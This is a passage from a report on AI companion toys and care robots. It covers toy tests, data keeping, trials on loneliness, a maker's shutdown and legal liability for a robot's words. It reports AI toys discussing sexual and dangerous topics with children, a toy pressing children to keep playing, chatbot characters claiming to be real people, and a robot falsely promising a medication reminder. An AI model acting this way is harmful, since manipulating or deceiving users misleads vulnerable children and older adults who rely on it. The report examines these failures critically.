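When a researcher said "I want to play with my friends", Miko started a nursery rhyme video. Murray and colleagues could not tell whether this was deliberate. The robot may simply have treated "play" as a command. The purpose of other features was clearer. Miko gave users "gems" for each day they used it, and after each exchange its screen suggested four things to do next. The last suggestion was sometimes available only to subscribers.

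Ritvik Sharma, Miko's senior vice president of growth, said the robot encourages children to spend more time with friends and family, according to The Republic's *Advocacy groups urge parents to avoid AI toys this holiday season*. The company's website advertised "Artificial Intelligence. Genuine friendship." Sharma could be right about some conversations, since the toys' replies varied between tests. Researchers could test the effect of the goodbyes by giving some children a version with neutral farewells and comparing how readily each group stops playing.

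### How the toys listen and what they keep

Among the toys tested in 2025, Kumma had the weakest guardrails but the safest microphone. It recorded only while someone pressed its paw, which even a small child can understand. Miko 3 listened for its name and then kept recording until ten seconds after the user had finished speaking. Grok listened whenever it was on, and surprised the researchers several times by joining nearby conversations.

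In the 2026 tests, Grok was still listening all the time, and so was the Ropet Kamomo, a robotic pet. The Ropet also unexpectedly photographed a researcher, even in its "Minor Mode", which its maker claims prevents new photos. This is more serious than a missing warning, because a parent who turned on that setting would have good reason to think the camera was off.

The companies also differ in what they store:

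- Curio says it promptly deletes the audio and keeps a written transcript for 90 days. Murray and colleagues took the transcripts to be for parents, but Curio told KTVU's *Experts warn against AI toys for kids* that it keeps them for "quality and safety checks".
- Miko says it may keep biometric data, such as facial recognition data, for up to three years, and may use transcripts to improve its speech recognition.
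- FoloToy had no policy that the researchers could find. Kumma also worked without asking for a parent's consent, and its setup used an unsecured wireless connection.

Transcripts are the best way for parents to find out what a toy has said, but they also give a company a written record of a child's private conversations. Curio's app showed parents full and reasonably accurate transcripts. Miko's app gave only summaries, and in one week it reported 19 minutes of use when the researchers had used the robot for over an hour. None of the toys could alert a parent when a conversation turned to something worrying.

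### How the companies responded

OpenAI suspended FoloToy for breaking its policies in November 2025, within days of PIRG's report, as NPR reported in OPB's *consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025). Those policies require companies that use OpenAI's models to keep minors safe. FoloToy stopped selling all its products and promised a company-wide safety audit, according to *OpenAI Blocks Toymaker After Its AI Teddy Bear Is Caught*. *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* reports that FoloToy's teddy bear was on sale again by mid-December, and that PIRG found it no longer explained matches or kink.

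The suspension may not have fully cut off FoloToy's access to OpenAI's models. FoloToy later claimed to offer OpenAI's GPT-5.1, while OpenAI told PIRG that the company's access was still revoked. Futurism considers several explanations, including a false claim by FoloToy or a new account under another name. Suppliers also did little to check who was building what, and those that act only after a consumer group complains leave most of the testing to that group. Gadget Review's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT* reports that in March 2026 PIRG found more than 20 toys that ran on OpenAI's models, and that PIRG's researchers built simulated teddy bear chatbots on three major platforms in under 15 minutes each.

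Shops reacted faster in 2026. Amazon, Walmart and Macy's had withdrawn the panda and the bunny by 21 November (Belsky, 2026, *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations*; Wingfield, 2026, *Major retailers pull AI toys for children amid concerns*). Two days later, more than 155 groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling chatbot toys for under-16s until independent tests showed they were safe. By 2 December Amazon had removed most of its AI toys for children, but eBay had not followed.

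Giella (2026) reports in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* that the removals included toys from Curio and Miko. Both companies' toys had kept to firmer limits than Kumma in 2025, so Amazon was no longer removing only the toys with the worst transcripts. Critics could fairly say that this gives makers less reason to build better guardrails. The coalition argues that makers should show a toy is safe before children get it, because withdrawing toys one at a time means waiting for each to fail.

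Sellers can also easily evade the removal of a single product. Amazon took down a plush bunny that had given testers a dangerous answer about whether children can consent to being touched, but the toy returned after 48 hours under a different retailer, according to Bot Mutiny's *Child Safety Groups Urge Amazon, eBay to Stop AI Toys* (2026). Amazon then removed it again.

Amazon now requires brands to get approval before they sell AI toys, but the advocacy group Fairplay says it is unclear how this will work and that a few toys have slipped through. AI companions for adults remain on sale. Many earlier listings promoted a toy for children as young as three but gave an age setting of 16 to 18, so Amazon will have to check who a toy is clearly made for as well as the age its seller enters.

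## Do companion robots help or harm the people attached to them?

Toy testers recorded what the toys said, but nobody followed the children to see how they fared. Anyone who judges the ethics of a robot's show of affection by its effects, as the Sharkeys do, needs evidence of those effects. Sparrow and Danaher argue on other grounds, but they too have reason to care whether a robot leaves a lonely woman with fewer visitors.

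The Sharkeys fear that people attached to companion robots will lose human contact and practice in friendship. Critics also predict that these users will come to depend on the robot and confide things that a company then stores. Supporters predict that the robots will reduce loneliness and distress, give practice in talking to people who rarely get any, and give carers some relief. Each prediction may be right about some people.

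### A robot seal with and without its motor

The largest trial tested Paro, which does not speak. In *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool*, Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 28 Australian care homes, with 415 participants with dementia, to three groups. In nine homes, residents spent 15 minutes alone with Paro on three afternoons a week for ten weeks. In ten homes, residents had the same sessions with a Paro that had its robotic features disabled. The other nine homes continued their usual care.

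The disabled Paro is the most useful part of the design because it separates the effect of the robotic features from the effect of a soft toy. Residents looked at the working Paro much more than at the disabled one (an effect size of 0.61, in standard deviations) and talked to it somewhat more (0.29). But after ten weeks, the working Paro had not improved their mood or agitation significantly more than the disabled one had. Compared with usual care, the working Paro gave residents slightly more pleasure (0.20) and slightly reduced the agitation visible on video (0.12). Staff ratings of agitation did not differ between the groups, though many staff left the forms unfinished.

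Some of the benefit was novelty. In a separate week-by-week analysis, Paro's advantage over usual care in pleasure fell from 0.78 in the first week to 0.35 in the tenth, and was gone five weeks after the sessions ended. Moyle and colleagues conclude that a soft toy may be enough when money is short, and that Paro should not replace time with staff.

Smaller studies had been more encouraging. *Effectiveness of Companion Robot Care for Dementia* summarises a 2013 trial in New Zealand, in which 17 people spent time with Paro and 17 did crafts, watched films or played bingo. Loneliness and depression fell slightly in the Paro group. *Increasing efficiency and well-being?*, a review of the claim that care devices help both patients and services, found two studies in which Paro reduced the need for medication to treat symptoms such as anxiety. That would be a relief to patients and carers, but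 the Australian trial gives little reason to expect staff to notice calmer residents.

### What ElliQ's users report

*ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* (Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known figures for a talking robot, from a survey of people who had used ElliQ for at least 30 days. Of the 278 users approached, 173 replied. Of those who replied, 80% agreed that they felt less lonely with the robot, 74% said their quality of life was better or very much better, and 56% said the robot helped them connect with other people.

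The survey had no comparison group without robots, so it cannot show how many users would have felt better anyway. People who replied had also used the robot on more days than people who did not reply. ElliQ itself asked the questions, so owners might have hesitated to say that it had not helped. In one of Clifford Nass's experiments, people rated a computer more favorably when the computer itself asked for the rating. The paper also repeats a claim by New York State's Office for the Aging of a "95% reduction in loneliness" among 107 users, without explaining whether loneliness fell by 95% or 95% of users reported some improvement.

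Employees of Intuition Robotics helped write the paper, and they acknowledge that the robot needs randomised trials. Public programmes, such as Medicaid in Washington State, already pay for it without those trials.

### A controlled trial with people behind the voice

A Japanese trial comes closer to testing conversation at home. Murayama and Takase (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness*, recruited 73 people aged 65 or over who felt lonely and lived alone in or near Tokyo. A randomly chosen half received a small talking robot, BOCCO emo, for four weeks, and the others received nothing until afterwards.

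Loneliness scores, on a scale from 20 to 80, fell by 3.7 points in the robot group and 0.6 in the other group. The difference of 3.1 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 5.9) is a little under 0.3 of a standard deviation. The researchers had treated a difference of 7 points as meaningful when they planned the trial. Well-being rose by 1.9 points more in the robot group on a 25-point scale, while depression did not change significantly. Participants knew which group they were in, which may have influenced their answers, and 94% of those who finished were women.

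Trained operators, working in shifts 24 hours a day, read each message sent to BOCCO emo and wrote the reply that the robot spoke. Relatives could send messages through it too. One 77-year-old wrote, "Having recently lost my husband, the robot's daily conversations were encouraging." Those conversations were with people who took care over their answers. Murayama and Takase think the results probably extend to automated robots because users of those describe similar experiences. But they also report that participants found the conversations more authentic because humans wrote the words, which is a reason to doubt that the results extend. The study had no third group that received the same messages by telephone, so it can't show whether the robot itself made a difference.

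### What the pooled trials show

Reviews have also combined results from many studies. *Wired for companionship* (Mehrabi and Ghezelbash, 2025) is the broadest. *Digital bridges to social connection* (2025) covers all kinds of digital help for loneliness and considers robots separately. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* (Gou, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2026) includes only randomised trials. Negative numbers in the table mean less loneliness.

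| Review | Evidence on loneliness | Effect size (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Mehrabi and Ghezelbash | 19 studies, 1,083 people, with and without control groups | −0.59 (−0.92 to −0.26) |
| *Digital bridges to social connection*: robot pets | 2 controlled studies | −1.17 (−2.24 to −0.11) |
| *Digital bridges to social connection*: conversational robots | 2 controlled studies | −0.08 (−0.64 to 0.48) |
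| Gou and colleagues | 3 randomised trials, 190 people | −0.67 (−2.57 to 1.23) |

Mehrabi and Ghezelbash's result looks the most impressive, but 11 of their 19 studies had no control group, and they found signs that small studies with disappointing results were missing. They suggest the pattern may be natural, since a robot is unlikely to make anyone much lonelier. But the missing studies could be ones in which the robot made no difference, and omitting those would still inflate the average. In the eight controlled studies the effect was larger, at −0.88. The interval printed for it just includes zero, although the p-value implies it should not, so a minus sign is probably missing.

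The three small trials in Gou and colleagues' review could not settle the effect on loneliness. The review reported "no significant effect", but the interval is wide enough to include a very large benefit, no effect or serious harm. Across seven trials, the review found a small fall in depression (−0.25). The fall came from programs that trained memory and thinking (−0.40), whereas systems meant mainly as company had almost no effect (−0.07, with an interval from −0.47 to 0.33). This gives little support to makers who sell friendship as the main benefit.

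None of these averages describes a robot with a language model. They combine results for Paro, Sony's AIBO, voice assistants and, in Gou and colleagues' case, a cognitive training program on a computer. Studies of robots that use language models have mostly measured whether people like them and keep talking to them. Qiu and colleagues note that many of these studies have only one session and no comparison with scripted dialogue, a human or ordinary care. There are some signs that these robots give people practice in talking. After five weeks of cognitive exercises led by one, older adults described pictures in more detail and repeated themselves less on a word task.

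The newest results are mixed. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* (2026) describes a two-month study of 60 older people living alone, in which loneliness, isolation and depression all improved more in the half who had an AI care robot. In a study of Hyodol, the Korean doll, loneliness and depression scores fell in some groups of users, but the changes were not statistically significant. *Examining the Potential of Social Robots to Increase Adherence in Internet-based CBT* (2026) reports that a robot helped people keep up with online therapy, but their loneliness and mood had not improved significantly after three sessions. Few participants had been in low spirits to begin with.

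### Does the robot replace people?

The Japanese trial is one of the few that measured whether a robot displaces human contact. Participants reported about 37 contacts a month with friends and relatives before it began, and the robot group's total changed by only 0.1 more than the other group's. But the confidence interval runs from 7.6 fewer contacts to 7.8 more, so the trial could have missed a drop of about a fifth in contacts. Four weeks is also a short time for a family to change its habits.

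Contact with other people could also rise. One woman in the trial introduced BOCCO emo to her friends, and another enjoyed talking with her grandchildren through it. In Robohub's *Could robots help tackle loneliness?* (2026), two Cardiff University researchers define loneliness as the feeling that one's relationships fall short, so they think a companion should help people keep up with others rather than replace them. The firm behind Familiar, a furry robot due in 2027, has adopted a similar test. Co-founder Ira Renfrew told Banino that success means users who are "more connected to your life, not more attached to the machine". The firm would go further than its competitors if it published figures on its customers' friendships as well as their satisfaction.

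Dependence is hard to detect in the available data because companies count heavy use as success. Some New York users spoke to ElliQ about 30 times a day, which Broadbent and colleagues present as high engagement. The same figure could describe a housebound man who previously had no one to chat with or a woman who has stopped ringing her sister. To distinguish these cases, researchers would have to ask what the conversations replaced.

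In a later analysis of the Japanese data, *Participant Characteristics Associated With Loneliness Reduction During a Digital Social Robot Intervention*, Murayama and Takase (2026) found that loneliness fell more among people who started with less social contact. If this holds up, robots may most help people who have the least human company to displace. However, the analysis had no comparison group, so it cannot show that the robot caused the difference.

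Other people find a talkative robot unpleasant. *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* collects complaints that robots which speak unprompted are rude, intrusive or patronising, or threaten users' independence. But people who like the robot may tell it too much. Broadbent and colleagues say the ElliQ programmes collected all usage and interaction data, with consent contained in the privacy policy and terms of service. No trial discussed here measured how often users regretted what they had told the robot, or whether they knew who could receive it.

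The evidence on social learning is even thinner for children. Critics point to babies in Romanian orphanages, whose development suffered because adults hardly interacted with them. But we can infer little from near-total neglect about a six-year-old who talks to a toy for half an hour. The more realistic worry is that a child who finds other children difficult may turn to the toy instead. Researchers could study this ethically by following families who have already bought such toys.

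### When the person thinks the robot is alive

Dementia is the hardest case. A resident may believe that Paro, a robotic seal, is alive and feel calmer with it, yet be unable to give informed consent. Moyle and colleagues obtained written consent from residents who could give it and from next of kin for the rest. They also asked each resident for verbal assent before every session. This protects residents by letting them refuse a session even if a relative has consented, but their assent does not show that they know Paro is a robot.

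Critics who appeal to dignity argue that respecting an adult includes not managing her through a false belief, especially one that would have embarrassed her when she was well. In their view, the people around her have a stronger duty to be honest with her because she can no longer protest. Staff who get used to handing out robot seals may also come to see her as a problem to keep quiet.

The argument for giving her the robot seal is that it relieves her distress, which is real whatever she believes. Explaining that the seal is a machine may upset her, and she may forget the explanation within hours. A nurse may not have time to sit with her instead, and Moyle and colleagues note that doctors commonly turn first to psychiatric drugs, despite their side effects and uncertain benefit. It would be inconsistent to refuse her a harmless comfort for the sake of her dignity and then sedate her.

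I think the argument from relief is stronger than the argument from dignity on whether to offer the seal, but weaker on what staff should say about it. Nobody has to correct her each time she strokes it, but a carer who tells her that the seal is real, or that it loves her, adds a deception that the comfort may not need. The trial partly supports this, because Paro did about as well for mood switched off as on. Switching it off doesn't rule out deception, though, since some people with dementia believe that a motionless doll is a baby. Families could also ask a person early in the illness whether she would want such a companion later, and give weight to her answer.

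Talking robots need their own evidence because, unlike Paro, which coos, a robot with a language model can tell someone that their dead husband will be home soon. According to Qiu and colleagues, some developers of dementia robots have left people with dementia out of their tests or used invented patients instead. Residents who become calmer are not always better off. Some residents in the Australian trial became angry because Paro had interrupted what they were doing, because other residents kept handling it, or because someone took it away.

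### When the robot falls silent

Moxie was a small robot with an animated face that talked with children aged five to ten and helped them practise social skills. Its American maker, Embodied, sold it for about $800. In December 2024 the company announced that it was closing because an expected investment had fallen through. Moxie relied on remote computers to hold conversations, so the robots would soon stop working, and Embodied said it could not pay refunds. It gave parents a letter to help them explain the shutdown to their children. It later released software that let owners who were comfortable with the technology run the service on a computer at home.

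A friend's death or a broken toy can also upset a child, but here a business decision caused the loss and left the machine intact. Aldebaran's liquidation in 2025 put Pepper's owners in a similar position. A supplier can cause the same problem, as when OpenAI suspended the maker of the Kumma bear. Companions that stay in service can also change. Intuition Robotics updates ElliQ's software every three or four weeks, and a new language model could alter the manner of a robot that someone has known for years.

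Researchers have learned little about such losses, even though every trial that lends people robots ends by taking them away. In the Australian trial, residents who had used the disabled Paro showed less pleasure than the usual-care group five weeks after their sessions stopped. The difference was small (0.25), and residents who had used the working robot showed no such drop, so it may be chance. In the Japanese trial, staff handed out the final questionnaire when they collected the robot, and nobody reported how lonely the participants felt a month later.

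Embodied could not guarantee that it would stay in business, but it knew that children would become attached to the companion it sold, and it could have planned for the company's failure. Before selling such a robot, a company should tell buyers plainly what the robot can still do if the service ends and how long the company has the money to run it. It should set aside enough money to keep the service running for several months after announcing a shutdown, and leave a working copy of the software with someone who can release it. If the company's assets are sold, the buyer should not receive transcripts of children's conversations. Embodied's home software shows that a fallback was possible, but parents should not have to run a server to get what the company promised.

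These measures cost money, and small companies may say they could not launch a robot if they had to take them. But without these measures, the family carries the risk without knowing it. The robot's last words also need thought. A simple explanation and time to say goodbye would help a child, while hearing "I'll miss you" would give her one more thing to worry about.

### What a longer trial would have to count

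Anthony Niemiec has lived with an ElliQ for about four years, but the longest period of use that Mehrabi and Ghezelbash list is 12 weeks. They say it is unclear whether the benefit lasts once the novelty wears off. Attachment, dependence and changes in a family's visiting habits take longer than 12 weeks to develop.

A useful trial would run for at least a year and compare a robot that uses a language model with a scripted robot, regular telephone calls from a volunteer, and ordinary care. The telephone group matters because a council deciding whether to pay for robots could spend the money on human contact instead. Researchers would record visits and calls as they happened, since lonely people may misremember them, and would separately ask relatives whether they had begun to visit less often. The researchers would need to recruit more men and, with proper safeguards, people with dementia.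 They should also follow up with participants several months after collecting the robots, or let participants keep them.

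## Who is responsible for what a robot says?

Someone harmed by a robot's words may not know whom to blame, because several companies and people can contribute to a single sentence. By contrast, when Embodied closed, Moxie's owners knew which company had let them down.

### The parties behind one sentence

Suppose a care robot tells a resident, "I'll remind you at one." One company trained the language model, another wrote the app that instructs it, and a third built the robot. A distributor sold it to a care home, which is the deployer, the organisation that puts a robot into use with people.

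| Party | What it can foresee | What it can change | What it can observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model supplier | General weaknesses, such as false promises in some languages | The model, and who may use it | Text sent to its computers, but rarely what happens afterwards |
| App developer | What users of this product will probably ask | Hidden instructions, functions and filters | Test results, and conversations if it stores them |
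| Robot maker | Failures of microphones, sensors and motors | The hardware, and which apps run on it | Technical faults |
| Seller | What its advertising leads buyers to expect | The advertising, and whether to stock the robot | Complaints and returns |
| Deployer | Who will use the robot and how frail they are | What residents use it for | Daily use and accidents |
| Staff | A particular resident's habits | Whether to give the reminder themselves | What they overhear |
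| User | Her own needs | What she asks, and how far she relies on the answer | The robot's words, but not whether a function ran |

One company can fill several of these roles. Even then, the people who know how a robot is used are often not the people who control what it says. The model supplier could correct an error in thousands of products at once, but it does not know that a resident takes a tablet at one o'clock. The nurse who does know has never seen the robot's hidden instructions. The app developer seems best placed to prevent the harm from a false promise of a reminder, because it decided which functions the robot would have and what to tell the model about them.

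### Does a learning machine leave nobody to blame?

Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that machines that learn can cause harm for which nobody is to blame. He starts from the idea that people are responsible only for what they can control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose differently. With ordinary products, the instructions divide responsibility between the user and the manufacturer. Someone who uses a candle normally and burns down her house is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

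Matthias imagines an advanced version of Sony's robot dog AIBO that can change the way it walks. It learns that galloping saves its battery, and while galloping it runs into a small child. The manufacturer did not program it to gallop, and the parents could not have predicted that it would. Matthias thinks it would be unjust to blame either. He calls this a responsibility gap, which occurs when a machine causes harm and no person seems to meet the conditions for blame.

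A robot with a language model differs from the galloping dog in that the supplier usually fixes the model before anyone talks to it, so developers can test the same version many times. They still cannot predict each sentence, but they may not need to in order to be responsible for what the robot says. We blame a driver who speeds past a school, even though he does not know which child might step into the road, because he knows the kind of risk he is taking. Matthias rejects statistical knowledge of this sort as an answer, since knowing that 97% of lifts work almost perfectly does not guarantee that a particular lift will, but responsibility for taking a risk does not require certainty about the result.

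Critics therefore look at the decision to use the machine. *responsibility gaps-A*, a set of university course notes, gives the example of an army commander who deploys a killer robot. The commander does not control each shot, but is at least partly responsible for knowingly sending a robot that could commit a war crime. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might similarly be responsible for selling a learning lift without a proper warning of its dangers. He calls this "a different point", but it may be the main one for companion robots, because their makers choose what to advertise and whom to sell to.

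Matthias also assumes that society needs learning machines because simpler ones could not explore planets or control traffic. This justification is much weaker for a robot that promises reminders, because an alarm clock can give them too.

Some of the responsibility gap remains. A developer might test its robot in every language, state its limits and check its promises, and one resident might still hear a false promise. Blaming the developer for it would seem harsh. But even a blameless company can owe an injured person money, an explanation and a repair, and the law can require it to pay without finding it at fault. Matthias discusses moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the gap look wider than it is.

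### Whose words are they?

When a robot speaks a sentence that nobody wrote or read beforehand, it is unclear whether the sentence has an author. *Artificial Speech and Its Authors* (Nickel, 2013) distinguishes the content of the words from their force, meaning what someone does by saying them, such as promising or warning. A human speaker normally supplies both. When a route planner produces directions from Amsterdam to Irkutsk that no human has ever considered, the content comes from the machine. But Nickel thinks it would be absurd to hold a computer to a promise. If anyone is to answer for its promises, we have to assign that responsibility to a person or company.

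Nickel uses the term proxy speech for what a machine says on behalf of the company that deploys it. The company would answer for the machine's words, much as a father answers for a purchase when he sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy wholewheat flour, even though she picks the brand and talks to the shopkeeper. Nickel warned that a company might try to escape this responsibility. For example, an airline whose ticketing system missed a price rise might claim that the system's agreements did not reflect the airline's intentions.

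Proxy speech fits a ticketing system better than a companion robot. Lisa has one task, whereas a robot built for open-ended conversation may discuss medicine, divorce and the neighbours within an hour. Its deployer may have wanted it to discuss only one of these, but still chose a robot that could discuss them all. The theory also leaves open who is responsible when several companies are involved. Nickel suggests the person or company that deploys the machine, while *What Might Machines Mean?* treats artificial speakers as proxies for their human creators, so either the care home or the app developer could be responsible for the reminder. Danaher's "Cyrano de Bergerac" question, about whose motives a robot's signals serve, may help to choose between them, but not when the robot says something by mistake that serves nobody.

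The Sharkeys prefer to divide responsibility for harmful deception among the people who make, market and use robots. They don't hold the robot itself responsible, because it can do only what people have programmed or trained it to do. In one experiment robots "evolved" deceptive signals, but even then people had designed the conditions and the goal. The Sharkeys are reluctant to put much responsibility on users, because people can hardly help responding to a machine that seems to need them. Carli similarly distinguishes anthropomorphism from "anthropomorphisation", a designer's decision to exploit it. Designers have the expertise to foresee the effect and correct it, even if they never meant to deceive anyone.

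Sharing responsibility is fair when several parties contributed, but each can then blame the others. The Sharkeys propose a partial remedy. They want manufacturers and sellers to prove, before they sell a robot for children or vulnerable adults, that it does no psychological harm, as drug companies must do for medicines. That would at least make one party responsible for the evidence.

### Could the robot be liable itself?

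In February 2017, the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution asking the European Commission to consider a special legal status for robots in the long run. The most sophisticated autonomous robots would become "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they caused. This status would not depend on robots having feelings, just as companies are legal persons without having feelings.

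The best argument for the idea is that an injured person could claim against the robot and be paid from an insurance policy or fund attached to it. She would not have to find out whether the model supplier, the app developer or the care home had made the mistake.

The main objection to robot personhood is that it would shield the people behind the robot from liability. A robot owns nothing unless somebody gives it money. A company could attach a small fund to a risky robot, keep the profits, and tell anyone with a serious injury to claim against the machine. It would then have less reason to make the machine safe. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the proposal in 2018, and by 2020 the Parliament itself considered legal personality for AI systems unnecessary. Compulsory insurance could achieve the practical aim of giving injured people a single place to claim without making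 the robot a legal person.

### Four kinds of legal claim

The details differ between countries, but an injured person can usually try four routes:

- **Negligence.** Someone who owed her reasonable care did not take it, and this harmed her. A careless false statement can count if she reasonably relied on it.
- **Defective product.** A product was less safe than it should have been, and this harmed her. In many countries she does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.
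- **Misleading statements to consumers.** A business deceived customers about what it was selling. Regulators can often act on this as well as customers.
- **Contract.** A seller or service provider did not deliver what it had agreed to deliver. Usually only the person who made the contract can claim.

No court appears to have published a judgment about the words of a social robot. The closest cases concern chatbots.

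### An airline and its chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and he asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told him he could apply within 90 days of the date on his ticket, even if he had already travelled. According to another page of the website, the airline did not accept applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights at full price and applied for the reduction, but the airline refused.

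In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt, a customer. The Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, called this "a remarkable submission" because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Nickel had predicted eleven years earlier that an airline would make this excuse. The tribunal found that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. It also saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another. Air Canada had to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages.

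The case was small, and the tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts. But its reasoning would apply easily to a hotel robot that quotes the wrong price for a room, since guests have no more reason to distrust the robot than the price list behind it. It is harder to apply to a companion robot, whose user may have dealt with a care home that never claimed the robot's words as its own.

Moffatt won partly because he had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Air Canada relied on contract terms it did not produce and gave no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been. The tribunal inferred that such evidence would not have helped the airline, and accepted the figure Moffatt said an employee had given him by phone.

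### A death and a settlement

The second case concerns Sewell Setzer III, who died by suicide in February 2024 at the age of 14. He had become strongly attached to chatbots on Character.AI, an app in which users talk to invented characters. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its two founders and Google. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of her claims continue. At that stage a judge assumes the claimant's allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish what caused Setzer's death.

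The companies argued that the US First Amendment, which protects free speech, barred the claims because users had a right to receive the chatbot's words. The judge accepted that the companies could rely on their users' rights. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech, because the companies had not explained why words strung together by a language model express anything. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a page by the American free-speech group FIRE, objects that her analysis was cursory and that the First Amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades.

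The companies also argued that the law on defective products did not apply because the app was a service. American courts generally do not treat ideas or words as products. The judge ruled that the app counted as a product for Garcia's complaints about its design, including the lack of age checks and the characters' human mannerisms, but not for her complaints about the ideas it expressed.

Three other parts of the ruling matter for robots:

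- Releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that the companies could control, so Garcia could argue that they had a duty to reduce it. This resembles the critics' reply to Matthias.
- Garcia could claim under Florida's consumer law that the characters deceived users by insisting they were real people.
- Google might be liable as the maker of a component. It would not have been enough that the app used technology similar to Google's published research, but Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology to the app and helped to integrate it.

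Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle in January 2026. The terms were secret and the filings contained no admission of liability, according to Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026). JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* reports that the court dismissed the case and gave the two sides 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case. As a result, no jury decided whether the app was defective. After the 2025 ruling, Goldman had warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that such early victories might give claimants "false hope". The settlement does not show whether that warning was right, because companies settle both strong and weak cases.

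A talking robot is more obviously a product than an app is, but it would still matter whether a complaint is about the robot's design or the ideas it conveys. If a robot reads a frightening story aloud, its maker can argue that the complaint is about the story. When a tester asked to leave, Miko 3 looked frightened and shook its body. The same defence would be much weaker in that case, because the maker designed the face and the movement.

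### The European rules from 9 December

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes clear that software, including AI systems, is a product. It replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products marketed on or after 9 December 2026. The original text excluded products marketed on 9 December itself, but the *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) includes them. Robots marketed before that date stay under the old rules unless a later update changes them substantially.

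A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how the maker presented the product, how people could be expected to use it, whether it can keep learning, and the needs of the people it is for. A court could therefore expect more of a robot sold to people with failing memories than of a novelty robot sold to students. The injured person does not have to prove carelessness. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) compares an app seller's position with a kettle manufacturer's. While companies control the software, they can also be liable for faulty updates and for failing to provide security updates.

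The directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that is not used exclusively for work, and the loss of private data. It does not cover financial loss alone, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out. Moffatt could not have used it to recover his fare, and neither could a woman who paid for a taxi to a pharmacy that her robot wrongly said was open.

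She could claim against the manufacturer, any company that sells the robot under its own brand, or the maker of a defective component. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she could claim against the importer. A care home that only uses the robot is not on this list.

An injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive helps in three ways:

- If she has enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence that it holds.
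- The court must presume a defect if the company does not disclose that evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- If the technology still makes proof excessively difficult, she may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely.

The company can try to rebut each presumption. It may also argue that a robot's false sentence is not a defect, because the directive's introductory text excludes information, such as the content of an e-book, from the meaning of "product". The Florida court drew a similar line, and no court has yet had the chance to apply the European version to a talking machine.

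Each member state also has to put the directive into its own law. Austria had only a draft on 4 December, according to Januschewsky. A directive does not normally bind private companies until it is put into national law, so people injured in Austria may have to rely on the older rules for a while.

People who sue over carelessness, for example by a care home, get no similar help with proof. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for such claims but withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and a member of the European Parliament discuss the gaps this left. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers are split over whether to bring such rules back.

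### One missed dose

In a hypothetical case from 2027, a home-care service lends a new companion robot to a woman of 78 who lives alone in an EU country that has adopted the new rules. She takes a tablet for epilepsy at one o'clock every day. She asks the robot to remind her, and it answers, "Of course, I'll remind you at one," although, like the app tested on Pepper, it has no reminder function. She misses the tablet, has a seizure that evening, falls and breaks her hip.

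| Route | Whom she might claim against | What would help her | Where the claim might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The app developer or the home-care service | Researchers had described this fault in 2024, and a short test would have revealed it | The service may have told her not to use the robot for medicines |
| Defective product | The robot maker or the app developer | She need not prove carelessness, and the law covers a broken hip | The company may call the sentence mere information, or dispute the cause of the seizure |
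| Misleading statement | The company that advertised the robot | An advertisement that promised help with medicines | She may never have seen it, and a refund would not pay for her care |
| Contract | The home-care service | A written promise that the robot would give reminders | Her son may have signed the contract, or it may not mention reminders |

The product claim looks the most promising if she bases it on the app's design rather than the robot's words. "I'll remind you at one" is harmless when a robot can set reminders. The fault is that the app let the robot confirm a task without checking that any function had run, which developers know how to prevent. A manufacturer can sometimes escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but this defence would be hard to use once a published study had described the fault.

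The model supplier could also be a defendant, as Google was in Florida. It would probably reply that its model worked normally and that the developer never told the model what the robot could not do. The claimant does not have to settle that dispute. If several companies are liable under the European rules, she can claim the whole amount from one of them and leave that company to recover the others' shares.

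The home-care service did not make the robot, but it knew that its client lived alone and took medicine for epilepsy. She would have a good argument that the service was careless if it stopped its daily telephone reminders because she now had a robot, but a poor one if it kept calling and she did not answer.

### Why the conversation record matters

To win the product claim, she needs evidence for each step between the robot's words and her injury:

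1. She asked for a reminder and the robot confirmed it. A recording or transcript could prove this.
2. No reminder existed. The software's task log, or a description of its functions on that date, could prove this.
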